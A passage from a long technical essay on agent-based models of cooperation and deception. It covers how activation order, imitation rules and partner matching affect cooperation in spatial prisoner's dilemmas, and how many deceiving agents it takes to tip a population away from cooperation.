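Defectors don't depend on timing in this way. A defector at the corner of a square block touches five cooperators and earns 9.15. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so the corner defector converts every cooperator it touches, whether agents update together or one at a time. Corners expand when 5b exceeds 9, and cooperators can retake straight borders when 3b is less than 6. Both conditions hold for b between 1.8 and 2.0. In that range, defectors and cooperators push each other back and forth under synchronous activation, but cooperators can't retake the borders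 when agents update one at a time.

Huberman and Glance objected that synchronous activation assumes a global clock, which natural social systems rarely have. People and animals act at different, unrelated times on information that may be old. They also tested the effect of old information alone by having agents update one at a time using delayed scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. This fits the border arithmetic, because a delayed score does not yet include the fourth cooperator.

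### What the reply defended

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* that their results held in continuous time, on irregular arrays and when winning was probabilistic. They did not deny the collapse Huberman and Glance found. According to Saif and Gade's summary of the reply in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), cooperation survives asynchronous updating for some values of b, and synchronous and asynchronous updating lead to different end states when b is between 1.8 and 2.0. Nowak and his co-authors also defended discrete generations as biologically realistic, since many organisms interact for a season and then reproduce.

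Huberman and Glance showed that one striking result depended on a global clock, but they tested too little of the parameter range to conclude that space doesn't help cooperators. The reply covered more conditions but presented them as snapshots of the grid. Grilo and Correia complain in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* that such snapshots make it hard to measure how much difference the order made. The argument from realism doesn't settle the matter either. Fatès calls it incomplete, because a model simplifies its subject and need not reproduce every detail.

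Saif and Gade tested cases between synchronous and asynchronous updating by letting each agent update with probability p per step. At b = 1.83, on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, cooperators lasted when p was 0.905 and eventually died out when it was 0.8925. Cooperators therefore need nearly complete synchrony to survive, and die out if about one agent in ten misses its turn. As p falls, the long-run level of cooperation drops abruptly rather than gradually. Just below the threshold, cooperators and defectors can coexist for a very long time before the cooperators disappear. On their larger grid, Saif and Gade discarded the first million steps before measuring. A run of 1,000 ticks, the limit in the example model, could easily show steady cooperation in a population whose cooperators will eventually die out.

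### The imitation rule matters more

Nowak and May's agents always copy the highest scorer in their neighbourhood, whether it leads by 0.3 or by 10. A slight difference in timing can therefore change an agent's strategy, which can then change its neighbours' scores.

Most later models use gentler rules. Under the replicator rule, an agent looks at one randomly chosen neighbour. If that neighbour has done better, the agent copies it with a probability proportional to its lead. Roca and colleagues compared both activation orders across a wide range of two-strategy games on an eight-neighbour grid. With the replicator rule, the final levels of cooperation and the population's path to them were virtually identical under both orders. With copy-the-best, the results differed clearly in only one region, made up mostly of snowdrift games (in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate). Huberman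 and Glance's game lies at the edge of that region. Roca and colleagues conclude that activation order affects the results only in exceptional cases.

Grilo and Correia compared how much the synchrony rate affects cooperation under different imitation rules, using networks of 2,500 agents. They tested ten rates from 0.1 to 1, with 30 runs for every combination of settings, and matched the total number of individual updates so that slower schedules were not cut short. For each value of b, they calculated the standard deviation of the share of cooperators across the ten rates, and then summed these over eleven values of b. On networks with a tenth of the links rewired at random, the total was 0.014 for the replicator rule and 0.314 for copy-the-best.

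Grilo and Correia changed the rules one feature at a time and found two features that made the results sensitive to the order in which agents act. One is a strong tendency to copy the most successful neighbour. The other is a willingness to copy neighbours that have done worse, a form of noise. A little noise made the results slightly less sensitive to the order, whereas a lot made them more sensitive. Grilo and Correia say they don't know why noise has this effect.

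Whether asynchronous updating helps or harms cooperation also depends on the imitation rule. Grilo and Correia (2011) found in *Effects of asynchronism on evolutionary games* that updating agents one at a time harms cooperation only when agents are very likely to imitate their most successful neighbours. Under other rules, asynchronous updating generally helps cooperators if the order has any influence. The level of cooperation also usually changes smoothly between fully synchronous and one-at-a-time updating, so the jump that Saif and Gade found is unusual. For most imitation rules, synchronous activation therefore tends to understate cooperation, contrary to the famous warning from Huberman and Glance's case that it exaggerates cooperation.

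Even knowing the imitation rule, we can't safely predict whether the order will matter. The Fermi rule, the softer one that Szolnoki and Perc use, sometimes lets agents copy a worse performer, so by Grilo and Correia's account the order should matter. But in *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions* (2016), which uses that rule on three kinds of network, cooperation was nearly the same under both orders. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* is also an exception. Its agents, placed on a grid, copy the best performer instead, and the results were very similar under both orders.

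The effect of update order also depends on the game. In *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (2007), agents contribute to a shared pot instead of playing in pairs. At some settings, high noise suppressed cooperation under synchronous updating, while intermediate noise reduced it most under asynchronous updating. EvoLudo, the biologist Christoph Hauert's website of interactive simulations, includes a snowdrift game in which each agent has its own probability of cooperating. Placing these agents on a grid lowers cooperation from about 30% to about 10% under synchronous updating but raises it under asynchronous updating. If agents instead always cooperate or always defect, the order makes no qualitative difference.

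### Agents that move, reproduce and die

In all these models, the agents stay in place and the population is constant. In Joshua Epstein's demographic prisoner's dilemma (1998), agents instead wander over a grid whose opposite edges join, and play the agents they meet. The population changes because successful agents have offspring and unsuccessful ones die.

Radax and Rengs rebuilt this model and ran it under shuffled and random-draw activation. They also varied what they call the activation mode. In "by rule" mode, all agents move, then all play, then all reproduce. In "by agent" mode, one agent moves, plays and reproduces before the next agent acts. Running by rule keeps the population partly in step even if the order within each phase is random. They ran each of the four combinations of order and mode 100 times in each of Epstein's five settings and counted cooperators and defectors after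 1,000 periods.

| Setting | What Epstein changed | Differences among the four versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline, no maximum age | small |
| 2 | agents live at most 100 periods | marked when the program runs by agent |
| 3 | mutual cooperation pays 2 instead of 5 | large in both modes |
| 4 | mutual cooperation pays 1 | a change of order or mode led to extinction in almost all runs |
| 5 | mutual cooperation pays 5 again, 50% mutation | no longer increasing |

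Radax and Rengs attribute this pattern to complexity. They contrast it with Thomas Schelling's segregation model, in which agents only relocate and the choice between shuffled and random-draw activation hardly mattered. But settings 2, 3 and 4 have the same rules and differ only in how much cooperators earn from each other, and the risk of extinction rises from one setting to the next. A small disturbance in timing can wipe out a population with a thin margin when a richer one would survive it, and extinction is irreversible. On this reading, the sensitivity to order comes from how close the population is to an absorbing state, and a simple model can be just as fragile. Radax and Rengs suspect that the mutation rate in setting 5 is high enough to mask all other effects.

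Synchronous activation has a separate problem when agents move. Two agents can choose the same empty cell from the same past state, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule, and Radax and Rengs point out that such a rule often has no counterpart in reality. Shuffled and random-draw activation avoid the conflict because the first agent takes the cell before the second chooses.

The Mesa example is named after Epstein's model and comes with a warning that it is "known to be sensitive to the activation regime". However, the code adapts a different program, in which 2,500 agents stay on a fixed grid, never reproduce or die, and copy the neighbour with the highest total score. With a payoff of 1.6 for defecting against a cooperator, it is much closer to Nowak and May's model than to Epstein's. The warning is plausible for either model, but Radax and Rengs's results cannot support it here. The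 accompanying notebook runs the program only once under each order, which is too few runs to separate the effect of the order from chance.

Random-draw activation would be risky in that code because one line adds the payoffs from an agent's latest games to a running score each time the agent acts, and neighbours compare these scores. An agent drawn twice in a tick would collect twice the payoff and look more successful, whatever its strategy. In the example model, agents play fresh games for every comparison and keep no score, so an agent that misses a turn loses no payoff.

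### What to check and what to report

In the example model, shuffled, random-draw and synchronous activation should give similar results, because the model has no grid, its agents don't compete for places, and each compares itself with one randomly drawn agent instead of the best one in sight. A population close to the tipping point may still go either way under any of the three. Order could matter if a modeller moved the same agents onto a grid and let them copy their best neighbour.

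The experiments above all use open defectors. With deception, order can also matter when agents share what they have learned. Suppose an honest agent catches a deceiver and can warn others. If the program runs by rule, all agents exchange news before anyone plays again, so the warning arrives before the deceiver's next game. If it runs by agent, the deceiver may play several more games before the witness can warn the others. A modeller could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of gossip or detection.

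Radax and Rengs advise choosing the order that fits the process under study, such as synchronous activation for animals that all breed in spring. For many processes nobody knows the right degree of synchrony, and Fatès argues that the task is then to find out whether the results survive a change of scheme. That requires little extra programming, since in the Mesa example it means changing a single setting. A published description should contain enough for another team to repeat the check:

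- the procedure itself, step by step, because a label such as "random activation" is ambiguous
- whether agents see current or past scores, and whether scores carry over between turns
- how many individual updates make up a tick
- whether the program runs by rule or by agent, and how it resolves conflicts over places
- the software and its version, since NetLogo's `ask` command shuffles agents by default while Repast, another simulation toolkit, leaves them in list order unless the modeller intervenes
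- the main result under at least one other order, with the same total number of updates

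## How are partners matched, and what does the rule change?

The matching rule determines whom an agent meets when its turn comes in the activation order. The program may draw partners at random, regardless of what agents do, as in the example model. It may instead tie each agent to fixed neighbours, or let agents choose, refuse or leave their partners. The rule affects cooperation by changing how often cooperators meet one another and how many games each agent plays.

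### Random partners

The simplest rule is exact random pairing. The program shuffles the list of agents and pairs them off in order, so every agent plays exactly one game per round. With 80 honest agents and 20 deceivers, an honest agent has 79 honest agents among its 99 possible partners, while a deceiver has 80. Deceivers are therefore slightly more likely to meet an honest partner, but this advantage disappears as the population grows.

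Many programs instead activate agents one at a time and let each draw a random partner. An agent then plays the game it starts and any games that others start with it. If each of 100 agents starts one game per tick, an agent plays two games on average. About 37% of agents play only the game they start, 37% play two, 18% play three and 8% play four or more.

These differences in the number of games played matter if the program compares total payoffs. With 20 deceivers in the example model, a deceiver earns about 2.1 per game after the cost of deception. A deceiver that plays four games can expect about 8.4 in total, while an honest agent that plays once cannot earn more than 3. The deceiver looks more successful even though honest agents earn more per game. Under random matching, the differences only add noise, because every agent is equally likely to be picked. When agents choose their partners,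 the differences bias the comparison in favor of whatever traits get an agent picked. The example model avoids this by comparing average payoffs.

Totals also depend on the zero point of the payoffs. Subtracting 1 from every payoff lowers all totals equally if all agents play equally often. Otherwise, an exploited agent loses 1 in each extra game instead of scoring 0.

On a network, some agents can permanently play more games than others. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, placed 4,000 agents on networks where each had eight neighbours on average, though some had many more, and ran each setting 100 times. Under the replicator rule with summed payoffs, cooperation across a range of prisoner's dilemmas averaged 13.5% on networks built to resemble human social ties and 14.1% on networks with a few extremely well-connected agents. When they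 divided each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, cooperation disappeared on both kinds of network. They suspect that real situations lie between summed and averaged payoffs, because links become hard to maintain beyond some number. A finding that cooperation survives on networks may therefore depend on how the program added up the payoffs.

### How much sorting cooperation needs

The other effect of a matching rule is easiest to calculate in a donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Suppose that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator with probability x, and a non-cooperator's partner is a cooperator with probability y. Then, on average,

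cooperator's payoff = bx − c

non-cooperator's payoff = by

Cooperators earn more when b(x − y) > c. The difference x − y is the assortment r, which measures how much likelier a cooperator is than a non-cooperator to meet a cooperator. The condition for cooperation is therefore

r > c/b.

Let b = 3 and c = 1, so that r must exceed 1/3 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If cooperators meet cooperators 80% of the time and defectors meet them 30% of the time, r is 0.5. Cooperators earn 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 per game and defectors earn 0.9. Now suppose the defectors are deceivers that pass as cooperators and meet cooperators 60% of the time. Then r is 0.2 and deceivers earn 1.8. Cooperators still earn 1.4, so they fall behind only because deception raises the defectors' payoff.

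Under exact pairing, the two probabilities constrain each other because each mixed pair contains one agent of each type. *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (Sobkowicz, 2003) explains this constraint. If cooperators meet cooperators 80% of the time and deceivers meet them 30% of the time, then 60% of the population must be cooperators, since 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3. If deceivers in that population met cooperators 60% of the time instead, cooperators would also meet each other only 60% of the time, and r would fall to zero. Rates of 80% and 60% are possible only if 75% of the population cooperates, or if the rule counts only the games an agent starts.

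Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* shows that the two definitions agree, with r equal to the covariance between an agent's type and its partner's type, divided by the variance of the types. Kinship can produce this correlation, but according to *Evolution of Cooperation*, so can any process that brings similar agents together. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* calculates r both for relatives and for partners who choose each other.

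The simple threshold holds only if cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers it by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. Under exact pairing, r must then exceed (1 + f)/(3 + f), where f is the share of cooperators. This threshold is 1/3 when cooperators are very rare and 1/2 when nearly everyone cooperates.

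Honest agents in the example model meet partners at random, so r is practically zero. They can still outperform deceivers because detection makes deceivers less likely to receive cooperation. With 20 deceivers and a detection rate of 0.6, honest agents receive cooperation in about 80% of their games and deceivers in about 32%.

### Neighbours

On a grid or network, cooperators tend to end up next to cooperators without choosing their partners, because agents copy the neighbours they play with. *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation* cites a simple rule that selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents must have fewer than three neighbours on average, so selection does not favour cooperation on a grid where each agent has four. The rule assumes that agents die at random, that neighbours compete to fill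 the gap and that payoffs only slightly influence which neighbour succeeds. Other copying rules give different results, as the experiments on activation order showed.

Matching agents with their neighbours limits deceivers because a disguise doesn't change an agent's location. A deceiver can fool the cooperators next to it, but its disguise won't get it matched with cooperators on the other side of the grid.

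However, this kind of sorting needs stable neighbourhoods. Antonioni and Tomassini also moved agents at random, cutting nearly all of an agent's links and giving it as many new ones elsewhere. Cooperation fell as moves became more frequent, although the fastest rate they show was only one move per 50 strategy updates. Cooperation can still spread when agents move. In the simulation in *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics*, agents move and form groups, and cooperators become more common when rb > c, with r calculated from the groups that form during the run. Modellers can calculate r in their own simulations by counting who meets whom, which shows whether sorting or something else is sustaining cooperation.

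### Choosing a partner

Agents that choose their partners could produce far more assortment than a grid. *Positive and negative selective assortment*, by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, analyses a rule under which an agent looks at k random candidates and picks one that uses its own strategy, if there is one. Suppose 80% of the population cooperates and k = 3. A cooperator finds another cooperator unless all three candidates defect, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. A defector ends up with a cooperator only if all three candidates cooperate, which has probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Assortment is the difference between these probabilities, 0.48, which is enough for cooperation when b = 3 and c = 1.

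Even a very large sample of candidate partners cannot make full cooperation stable in this prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector among cooperators finds only cooperators, whichever type it seeks. With enough candidates, the population can instead settle into a mixture of mostly cooperators and a few defectors.

This version of choice favors cooperators because it makes defectors look for other defectors, even though every agent in a prisoner's dilemma earns more from playing a cooperator. If defectors also look for cooperators, and the chosen agent can't refuse, they find one 99.2% of the time, as cooperators do, so assortment in the games that agents start is zero. For choice to help, cooperators must either retaliate against the defectors that pick them or gain from being picked more often.

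*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) reports a well-known early experiment with learning agents. Each agent saw the last move of every other agent and chose one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse, and it could be chosen any number of times. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action, adjusts the estimates after each game and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent was rewarded only for its own results.

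Under random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. With partner selection, most interactions ended in mutual cooperation after about 15,000 training episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues averaged the results over 14 runs and describe four phases:

- At first the agents had not learned whom to pick, so cooperating brought no future benefit and almost all of them defected.
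- From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated and exploited them.
- From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell as agents learned to defect against exploiters. Tit for tat spread, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.
- From about episode 15,000, the population was mostly stable, with tit for tat as the most common strategy.

In the second phase, partner selection alone hurt cooperators because it led defectors to them. Cooperation took over only after enough agents had learned to retaliate. But an agent that punished a defector then had "defect" as its last move, so others were less likely to pick it next time. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty and earned more than retaliators in some phases, although it was the retaliators that limited defection.

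The result depended on how often agents tried random moves. More exploration brought them through the phases faster but left less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. The comparison with random matching can't separate the effect of better partners from the effect of more games, because popular agents played more often and being exploited earned them 0, which didn't lower their total. Capping how often others could pick an agent would show how much of the effect came from popularity.

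### What the choosers can see

In that experiment, every agent knew every other agent's latest move. Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed this knowledge in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (AAAI 2026). Their agents were again Q-learners with the same payoffs, but they remembered only what each partner had last done to them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the agent choosing a partner updated its partner preferences after a game. It rose to just over 40% when the chosen agent also updated its preferences.

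Leung and colleagues then let one randomly drawn agent watch each game and remember both players' moves, so an agent watched only one game per round on average. Even with so little information, more than 90% of interactions eventually ended in mutual cooperation in populations of 30 agents, over 20 simulations. With 50 agents, cooperation fell to about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%.

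Observation also changed whom agents picked. Agents with only their own experience chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, which left them exposed when a familiar partner changed its strategy. With observers, they chose an average of 4.26. But high exploration rates were again harmful and kept mutual cooperation below 80%.

This finding narrows the earlier one, because partner choice worked only when agents learned about games they had not played in. It is weak evidence about deception, however, because observers see the true moves and agents report nothing to each other. If agents had to ask observers about those moves, partner choice would depend on the kind of gossip that broke down in the simulations by Számadó and colleagues.

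### The address book

Cooperators can also survive through popularity alone, without spending most of their time with one another. In *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*, Chavalarias studied a model in which agents keep an address book. Each agent starts one game per period and moves first, and its partner sees the move before answering. If the partner cooperates, the first agent adds it to the book. Later the agent usually picks a partner from the book, but with probability e the program matches it with a random stranger. An agent can't refuse anyone, so it may answer many games in one period, and its payoffs from all of them add up.

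The population contains three types:

- Altruists always cooperate.
- Reciprocators cooperate as second movers if the first mover did. They cooperate with partners from their book, and with strangers only if there are enough other reciprocators.
- Selfish agents always defect as second movers. As first movers they look for altruists to exploit.

Each agent has about a 1% chance of dying per period. The program replaces each dead agent with a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy starts with an empty book.

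When 30% of first movers met strangers, populations that began with 80% selfish agents ended up fully cooperative. When 70% met strangers, all three types persisted for 250 generations, and the population circled around a mixture of about half selfish agents and roughly a quarter each of altruists and reciprocators. A few altruists could never invade an entirely selfish population. Reciprocators first had to become common by chance, which Chavalarias expects to be slow.

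No agent lists a selfish agent, because selfish agents never cooperate when picked, but any agent will list an altruist. In one network of 100 agents, the ten that appeared most prominently in other agents' books were all altruists. Chavalarias calls this "popularity not cliquishness", since altruists can survive even if they play more games with selfish agents and reciprocators than with other altruists.

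The condition r > c/b misses this because it assumes that all agents play equally often. In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, where cooperators earn 1.4 per game and deceivers 1.8, cooperators would earn more in total if they played at least 30% more games. But being chosen more often helps only if the additional games have a positive average payoff. In the address-book model, an exploited altruist earns 0, so a visit from a selfish agent doesn't reduce its total. If being exploited had a negative payoff, each of these visits would lower the altruist's total.

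The three fixed types also exclude an obvious kind of deceiver, an agent that cooperates when others pick it but defects in the games it starts. Such an agent would enter as many address books as an altruist and earn more from each altruist it visited. Chavalarias's selfish agents never use this strategy, so the model doesn't show that popularity would protect altruists against it.

### Refusing and leaving

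When agents can refuse partners, cooperators no longer have to play with defectors who choose them. Chavalarias describes an early model by Smucker and colleagues (1994), in which agents kept an expected payoff for each possible partner and refused partners whose expected payoff fell below a threshold. In small populations, this led to more cooperation than making everyone play everyone else. But to refuse a defector before their first game, an agent needs some sign of the partner's type, so refusal at that stage fails against defectors who are well disguised.

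Agents can leave a partner after a bad game without such a sign. Suppose that 80 honest agents and 20 deceivers pair up at random, and that nobody can recognise a deceiver until the first game is over. Pairs in which both cooperated stay together, and the other pairs split up. After one round, about 64 honest agents have honest partners and stay with them. The remaining 16 honest agents and the 20 deceivers pair up again at random. In the second round, about 89% of all honest agents have an honest partner, compared with about 46% of deceivers. Assortment, the difference between these two rates, has risen from roughly zero to 0.43.

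The rule lowers the chance of an honest partner from 80% to 43% for honest agents still in the pool, and newcomers would face the same odds. A deceiver can also adapt by cooperating for a while to keep its partner and defecting later. The rule differs from the random moves in Antonioni and Tomassini's network experiment, which broke up good partnerships as readily as bad ones.

### When deceivers can fake the trait

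Izquierdo and colleagues assume that choosers can see a candidate's strategy or "some reliable and highly correlated proxy". Deceivers weaken that correlation. In Bergstrom's model of imperfect labels, some cooperators look like defectors and some defectors look like cooperators. Agents that look cooperative pair with one another, which leaves those that look uncooperative to pair among themselves.

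The following table applies Sobkowicz's form of this rule to a population with 80% cooperators, of which 90% look cooperative. The donation game again has b = 3 and c = 1.

| Deceivers that look cooperative | Cooperators' chance of a cooperator | Deceivers' chance of a cooperator | r | Cooperators' lead per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.60 |
| 30% | 87% | 53% | 0.34 | +0.01 |
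| 50% | 83% | 66% | 0.17 | −0.48 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 | −1.00 |

Choosing partners by label stops protecting cooperators when about 30% of deceivers can pass as cooperators, even though the labels still help tell the two types apart. At 90%, both types look the same, so choosing by label is no better than drawing partners at random.

Sobkowicz adds the assumption that cooperators know their own type, so even a cooperator that looks like a defector refuses partners that look like defectors. This changes the outcome when deceivers are rare. In Bergstrom's version, a few deceivers can always persist because they pair with mislabeled cooperators. In Sobkowicz's version, those cooperators stay unmatched, and a fully cooperative population can be stable if the labels are accurate enough. His formula gives an unmatched cooperator the same payoff as one exploited by a defector, so it probably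 understates how well refusal works. If the labels are less accurate than chance, choosing partners by label gives deceivers more cooperative partners than cooperators get.

How long a label stays informative depends on how hard it is to fake. In the 2018 simulation by Sobkowicz described earlier, a defector loses more payoff the more it suppresses the signal of its true type. A record of past moves is harder to fake than an appearance, because a deceiver can improve it only by cooperating. But a deceiver may still gain by faking a short record. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, others see only an agent's last move, and a deceiver alternates between cooperating and defecting. Against unconditional cooperators it earns 3 and 4 in turn, an average of 3.5, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Against partners that play tit for tat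 on its record, it earns 0 when it cooperates and 4 when it defects, an average of 2. Alternating therefore earns more than steady cooperation if fewer than a third of its partners retaliate. The agents in that experiment could not have discovered this strategy, because their strategies depended only on the partner's last move and not on their own.

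## How many deceivers does it take to break cooperation?

Published answers differ widely from the example model's. In the example model, with a detection rate of 0.6 and a deception cost of 0.2, honest agents out-earn deceivers until about three-quarters of the population deceives. *We made deceptive robots to see why fake news spreads* (Korb, 2018) gives a figure of less than 1% for the fake-news simulation that Korb built with Carlo Kopp and Bruce Mills. The models have different rules, and the figures also measure different things, because "a fraction of deceivers" has three meanings.

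### Three meanings of a deceiver share

The starting share is the proportion of deceivers that the modeller puts into the population before the first tick. Imitation then changes this share, which may grow to 100% or shrink to zero. The tipping point d* is the starting share above which deceivers tend to spread and below which they tend to die out.

A modeller can also hold the share of deceivers fixed, by leaving deceivers and honest agents out of the imitation step, and measure how much a given number of deceivers reduces cooperation. In the example model, honest agents make a fraction 1 − d of all moves and cooperate unless they recognise a deceiver, so the proportion of cooperative moves is (1 − d)(1 − dq). At q = 0.6, this proportion is 98.4% with one deceiver in 100 agents and 70.4% with 20. Cooperation declines smoothly as d rises, without a threshold at which it breaks.

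In the third case, mutation keeps creating deceivers and selection keeps removing them, so their share is a result of the run. Suppose that in the example model one activation in 100 ends with the agent choosing honesty or deception at random. In a mostly honest population, this creates about one deceiver every two ticks. An honest agent there averages a payoff of 3, and a lone deceiver beats that only if it fools at least six of its ten partners, which happens 17% of the time. Mutation and selection hold deceivers at an average of about 0.75 per 100 agents indefinitely, and the population cooperates almost completely.

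Researchers can't tell from a small share of deceivers that arises by mutation whether deceivers harm cooperation. They have to compare the population with one that has no deceivers.

### The tipping point of the example model

An agent's partner is honest with probability 1 − d and a deceiver with probability d. An honest agent earns 3 from an honest partner. From a deceiver it earns 1 if it recognises the deceiver and 0 if it doesn't, which averages q. A deceiver earns 5 from an honest partner it fools and 1 from one that recognises it, which averages 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q. It earns 1 from another deceiver, and it loses k in every game. On average, then,

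honest agent's payoff = 3(1 − d) + dq

deceiver's payoff = (1 − d)(5 − 4q) + d − k

Subtracting the second from the first gives the honest agents' lead:

lead = (4q − 2 + k) − d(3q − 1)

The lead is zero at the tipping point, so

d* = (4q − 2 + k) / (3q − 1).

With q = 0.6 and k = 0.2, d* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. At that share both types earn 1.2 per game.

The first bracket in the expression for the lead is honest agents' advantage when deceivers are very rare, here 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The lead shrinks as deceivers spread because swapping an honest partner for a deceiver lowers an honest agent's expected payoff by 3 − q, or 2.4, but a deceiver's by only 4 − 4q, or 1.6.

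Without a cost of deception, the tipping point is 0.31 at a detection rate of 0.55, 0.50 at 0.60 and 0.73 at 0.70. Raising the detection rate by 15 percentage points therefore more than doubles the share of deceivers it takes to break cooperation. The tipping point is this sensitive because at q = 0.5 and k = 0 honest agents have no lead over even a single deceiver.

The formula gives a tipping point only when q is above about 1/2 and k is small. More exactly:

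- If q is below 1/2 − k/4 but above 1/3, the formula gives a negative number. Deceivers then earn more at every share, and a single one can be enough to start a takeover.
- If k exceeds 1 − q and q is above 1/3, the result is greater than 1. Honest agents then earn more even when nearly everyone deceives. At q = 0.6 this happens once the cost passes 0.4.
- If q is below 1/3, the lead grows as deceivers spread, so a value between 0 and 1 marks a stable mixture. With q = 0.2 and k = 1, for instance, the population settles at half deceivers.

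A program that follows the seven rules will tip near 75 deceivers but not exactly there, because two effects each move the tipping point by a few agents, in opposite directions. First, no agent plays itself, so a deceiver meets slightly more honest partners than an honest agent does. In a population of 100, this makes the expected payoffs equal at about 72 deceivers. Second, rule 6 depends only on which of two averages is higher. Near the tipping point, a deceiver's income comes from a few large wins, so it loses more of these comparisons than it wins even when the expected payoffs are equal. At a share of 0.75, ignoring the small difference in partners, the honest agent comes out ahead in 48% of comparisons and the deceiver in 44%, with ties in the rest.

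### Crossing the line by chance

With 20 deceivers in the population, a deceiver still wins about 23% of its comparisons with honest agents, while the honest agent wins about 72%, so roughly one in four changes of strategy is from honesty to deception. A run of these changes can push the population past the tipping point, after which the odds favour deception.

The chance that deceivers reach the tipping point before dying out depends heavily on population size. Suppose that 20% of the agents start as deceivers and the tipping point is 50%. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that every change is three times as likely to remove a deceiver as to add one. In a population of ten, reaching the tipping point takes three more deceivers, and the chance is about 3%. In a population of 100, it takes 30 more, and the chance is about one in 200 trillion. Both figures are too low because the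 true odds become more even as the share of deceivers approaches the tipping point, but the small population is still far more likely to reach it.

Mutation changes this calculation because it keeps reintroducing deceivers after they die out. Each new deceiver is another chance for deception to spread, so deceivers in a small population may eventually pass the threshold if the run is long enough. If cooperation survives 1,000 ticks with mutation, that result reflects how long deceivers take to pass the threshold as much as where the threshold is.

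### A threshold for lies instead of liars

Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, found a similar threshold in a model with 1,600 agents on a square grid whose opposite edges join. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent is a cooperator or a defector by default. In the main runs, agents play tit for tat against whatever their partner claims to have played last, and each agent reports its own last move truthfully with a certain probability. After every round, one of the four neighbours takes over each cell, and higher scorers are more likely to succeed. One replacement in ten also shifts the new agent's truthfulness up or down by 0.05.

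Populations that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ended up as truthful cooperators if all agents began by telling the truth 75% of the time, but as lying defectors if they began at 65%.

Hartvigsen hopes, based on this result, that lying will not spread beyond 25% of the population, but the 25% in his runs is how often every agent lies, not the share of agents that lie. At the start, cooperators lie as often as defectors, and a cooperator that lies about its last move passes itself off as a defector and provokes defection. These runs don't test a population in which a quarter of the agents are committed deceivers and the rest always tell the truth.

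Whether cooperation has broken down in Hartvigsen's model also depends on how it is measured. Each agent plays eight games per round. Truthful cooperators score 24, agents that all defect openly score 8, and lying defectors score 20. Hartvigsen explains that each lying defector gets its four neighbours to cooperate, scoring 5 points each time, and then cooperates with the same neighbours, who are also lying, and scores nothing. About half the moves in a population of lying defectors are therefore cooperative. A modeller would report a total collapse by counting strategies, but a much milder effect by counting moves or payoffs.

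Hartvigsen's paper contradicts itself on the effect of a single liar. He writes that one lying defector can invade any community, including truthful cooperators, but also that communities of truthful cooperators resisted invasion when he tested them. He ran each setting three times, which is too few to settle the question when chance affects the results so much.

### The fake-news simulation

The best-known claim that very few deceivers are enough to break cooperation comes from *Information-theoretic models of deception*. Kopp, Korb and Mills simulated 50 agents that met in random pairs and played for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran each setting 30 times for 5,001 steps, changing only the random seed. They chose 50 agents partly because it is of the same order as Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships one person can maintain, and partly because the program was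 slow. Even with 50 agents, the simulations took 14 days on a fast desktop processor.

In each generation the program removed the two agents with the lowest cumulative scores. It then picked a parent, favouring high scorers, and bred it with another agent chosen at random to produce two replacements. The reported runs began with an equal mix of cooperative strategies, such as tit for tat and unconditional cooperation. Permanent defectors could arise only by mutation, and the same was true of deceivers in the runs that the article presents.

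Kopp and colleagues varied the cost of Degradation, which randomises the victim's remembered moves, and of Corruption, which turns remembered defections into cooperation.

| | Degradation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Deception costs nothing | cooperation collapses after just over 2,600 generations | cooperation collapses after just over 500 generations |
| Deception has a moderate cost | cooperators and defectors reach a noisy balance; deceivers become few | deceivers come and go in waves; defectors stay common long after each wave |
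| Highest cost deceivers can bear | about 0.2 | about 0.9 |

Cooperation collapses completely but slowly. Only two of the 50 agents change per generation, so 2,600 generations replace the population about 100 times, and 500 generations replace it 20 times.

The payoffs help to explain the cost limits. When a deception makes a permanent defector's partner cooperate instead of defect, the defector earns 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. If deception costs 0.9 in every game, it is worthwhile only if this happens in more than 22.5% of games. Degradation also hurts the deceiver in some games, because a scrambled memory can make a willing cooperator defect. At a cost of 0.2, degradation needs a net gain in 5% of games to break even, and apparently it seldom achieved more.

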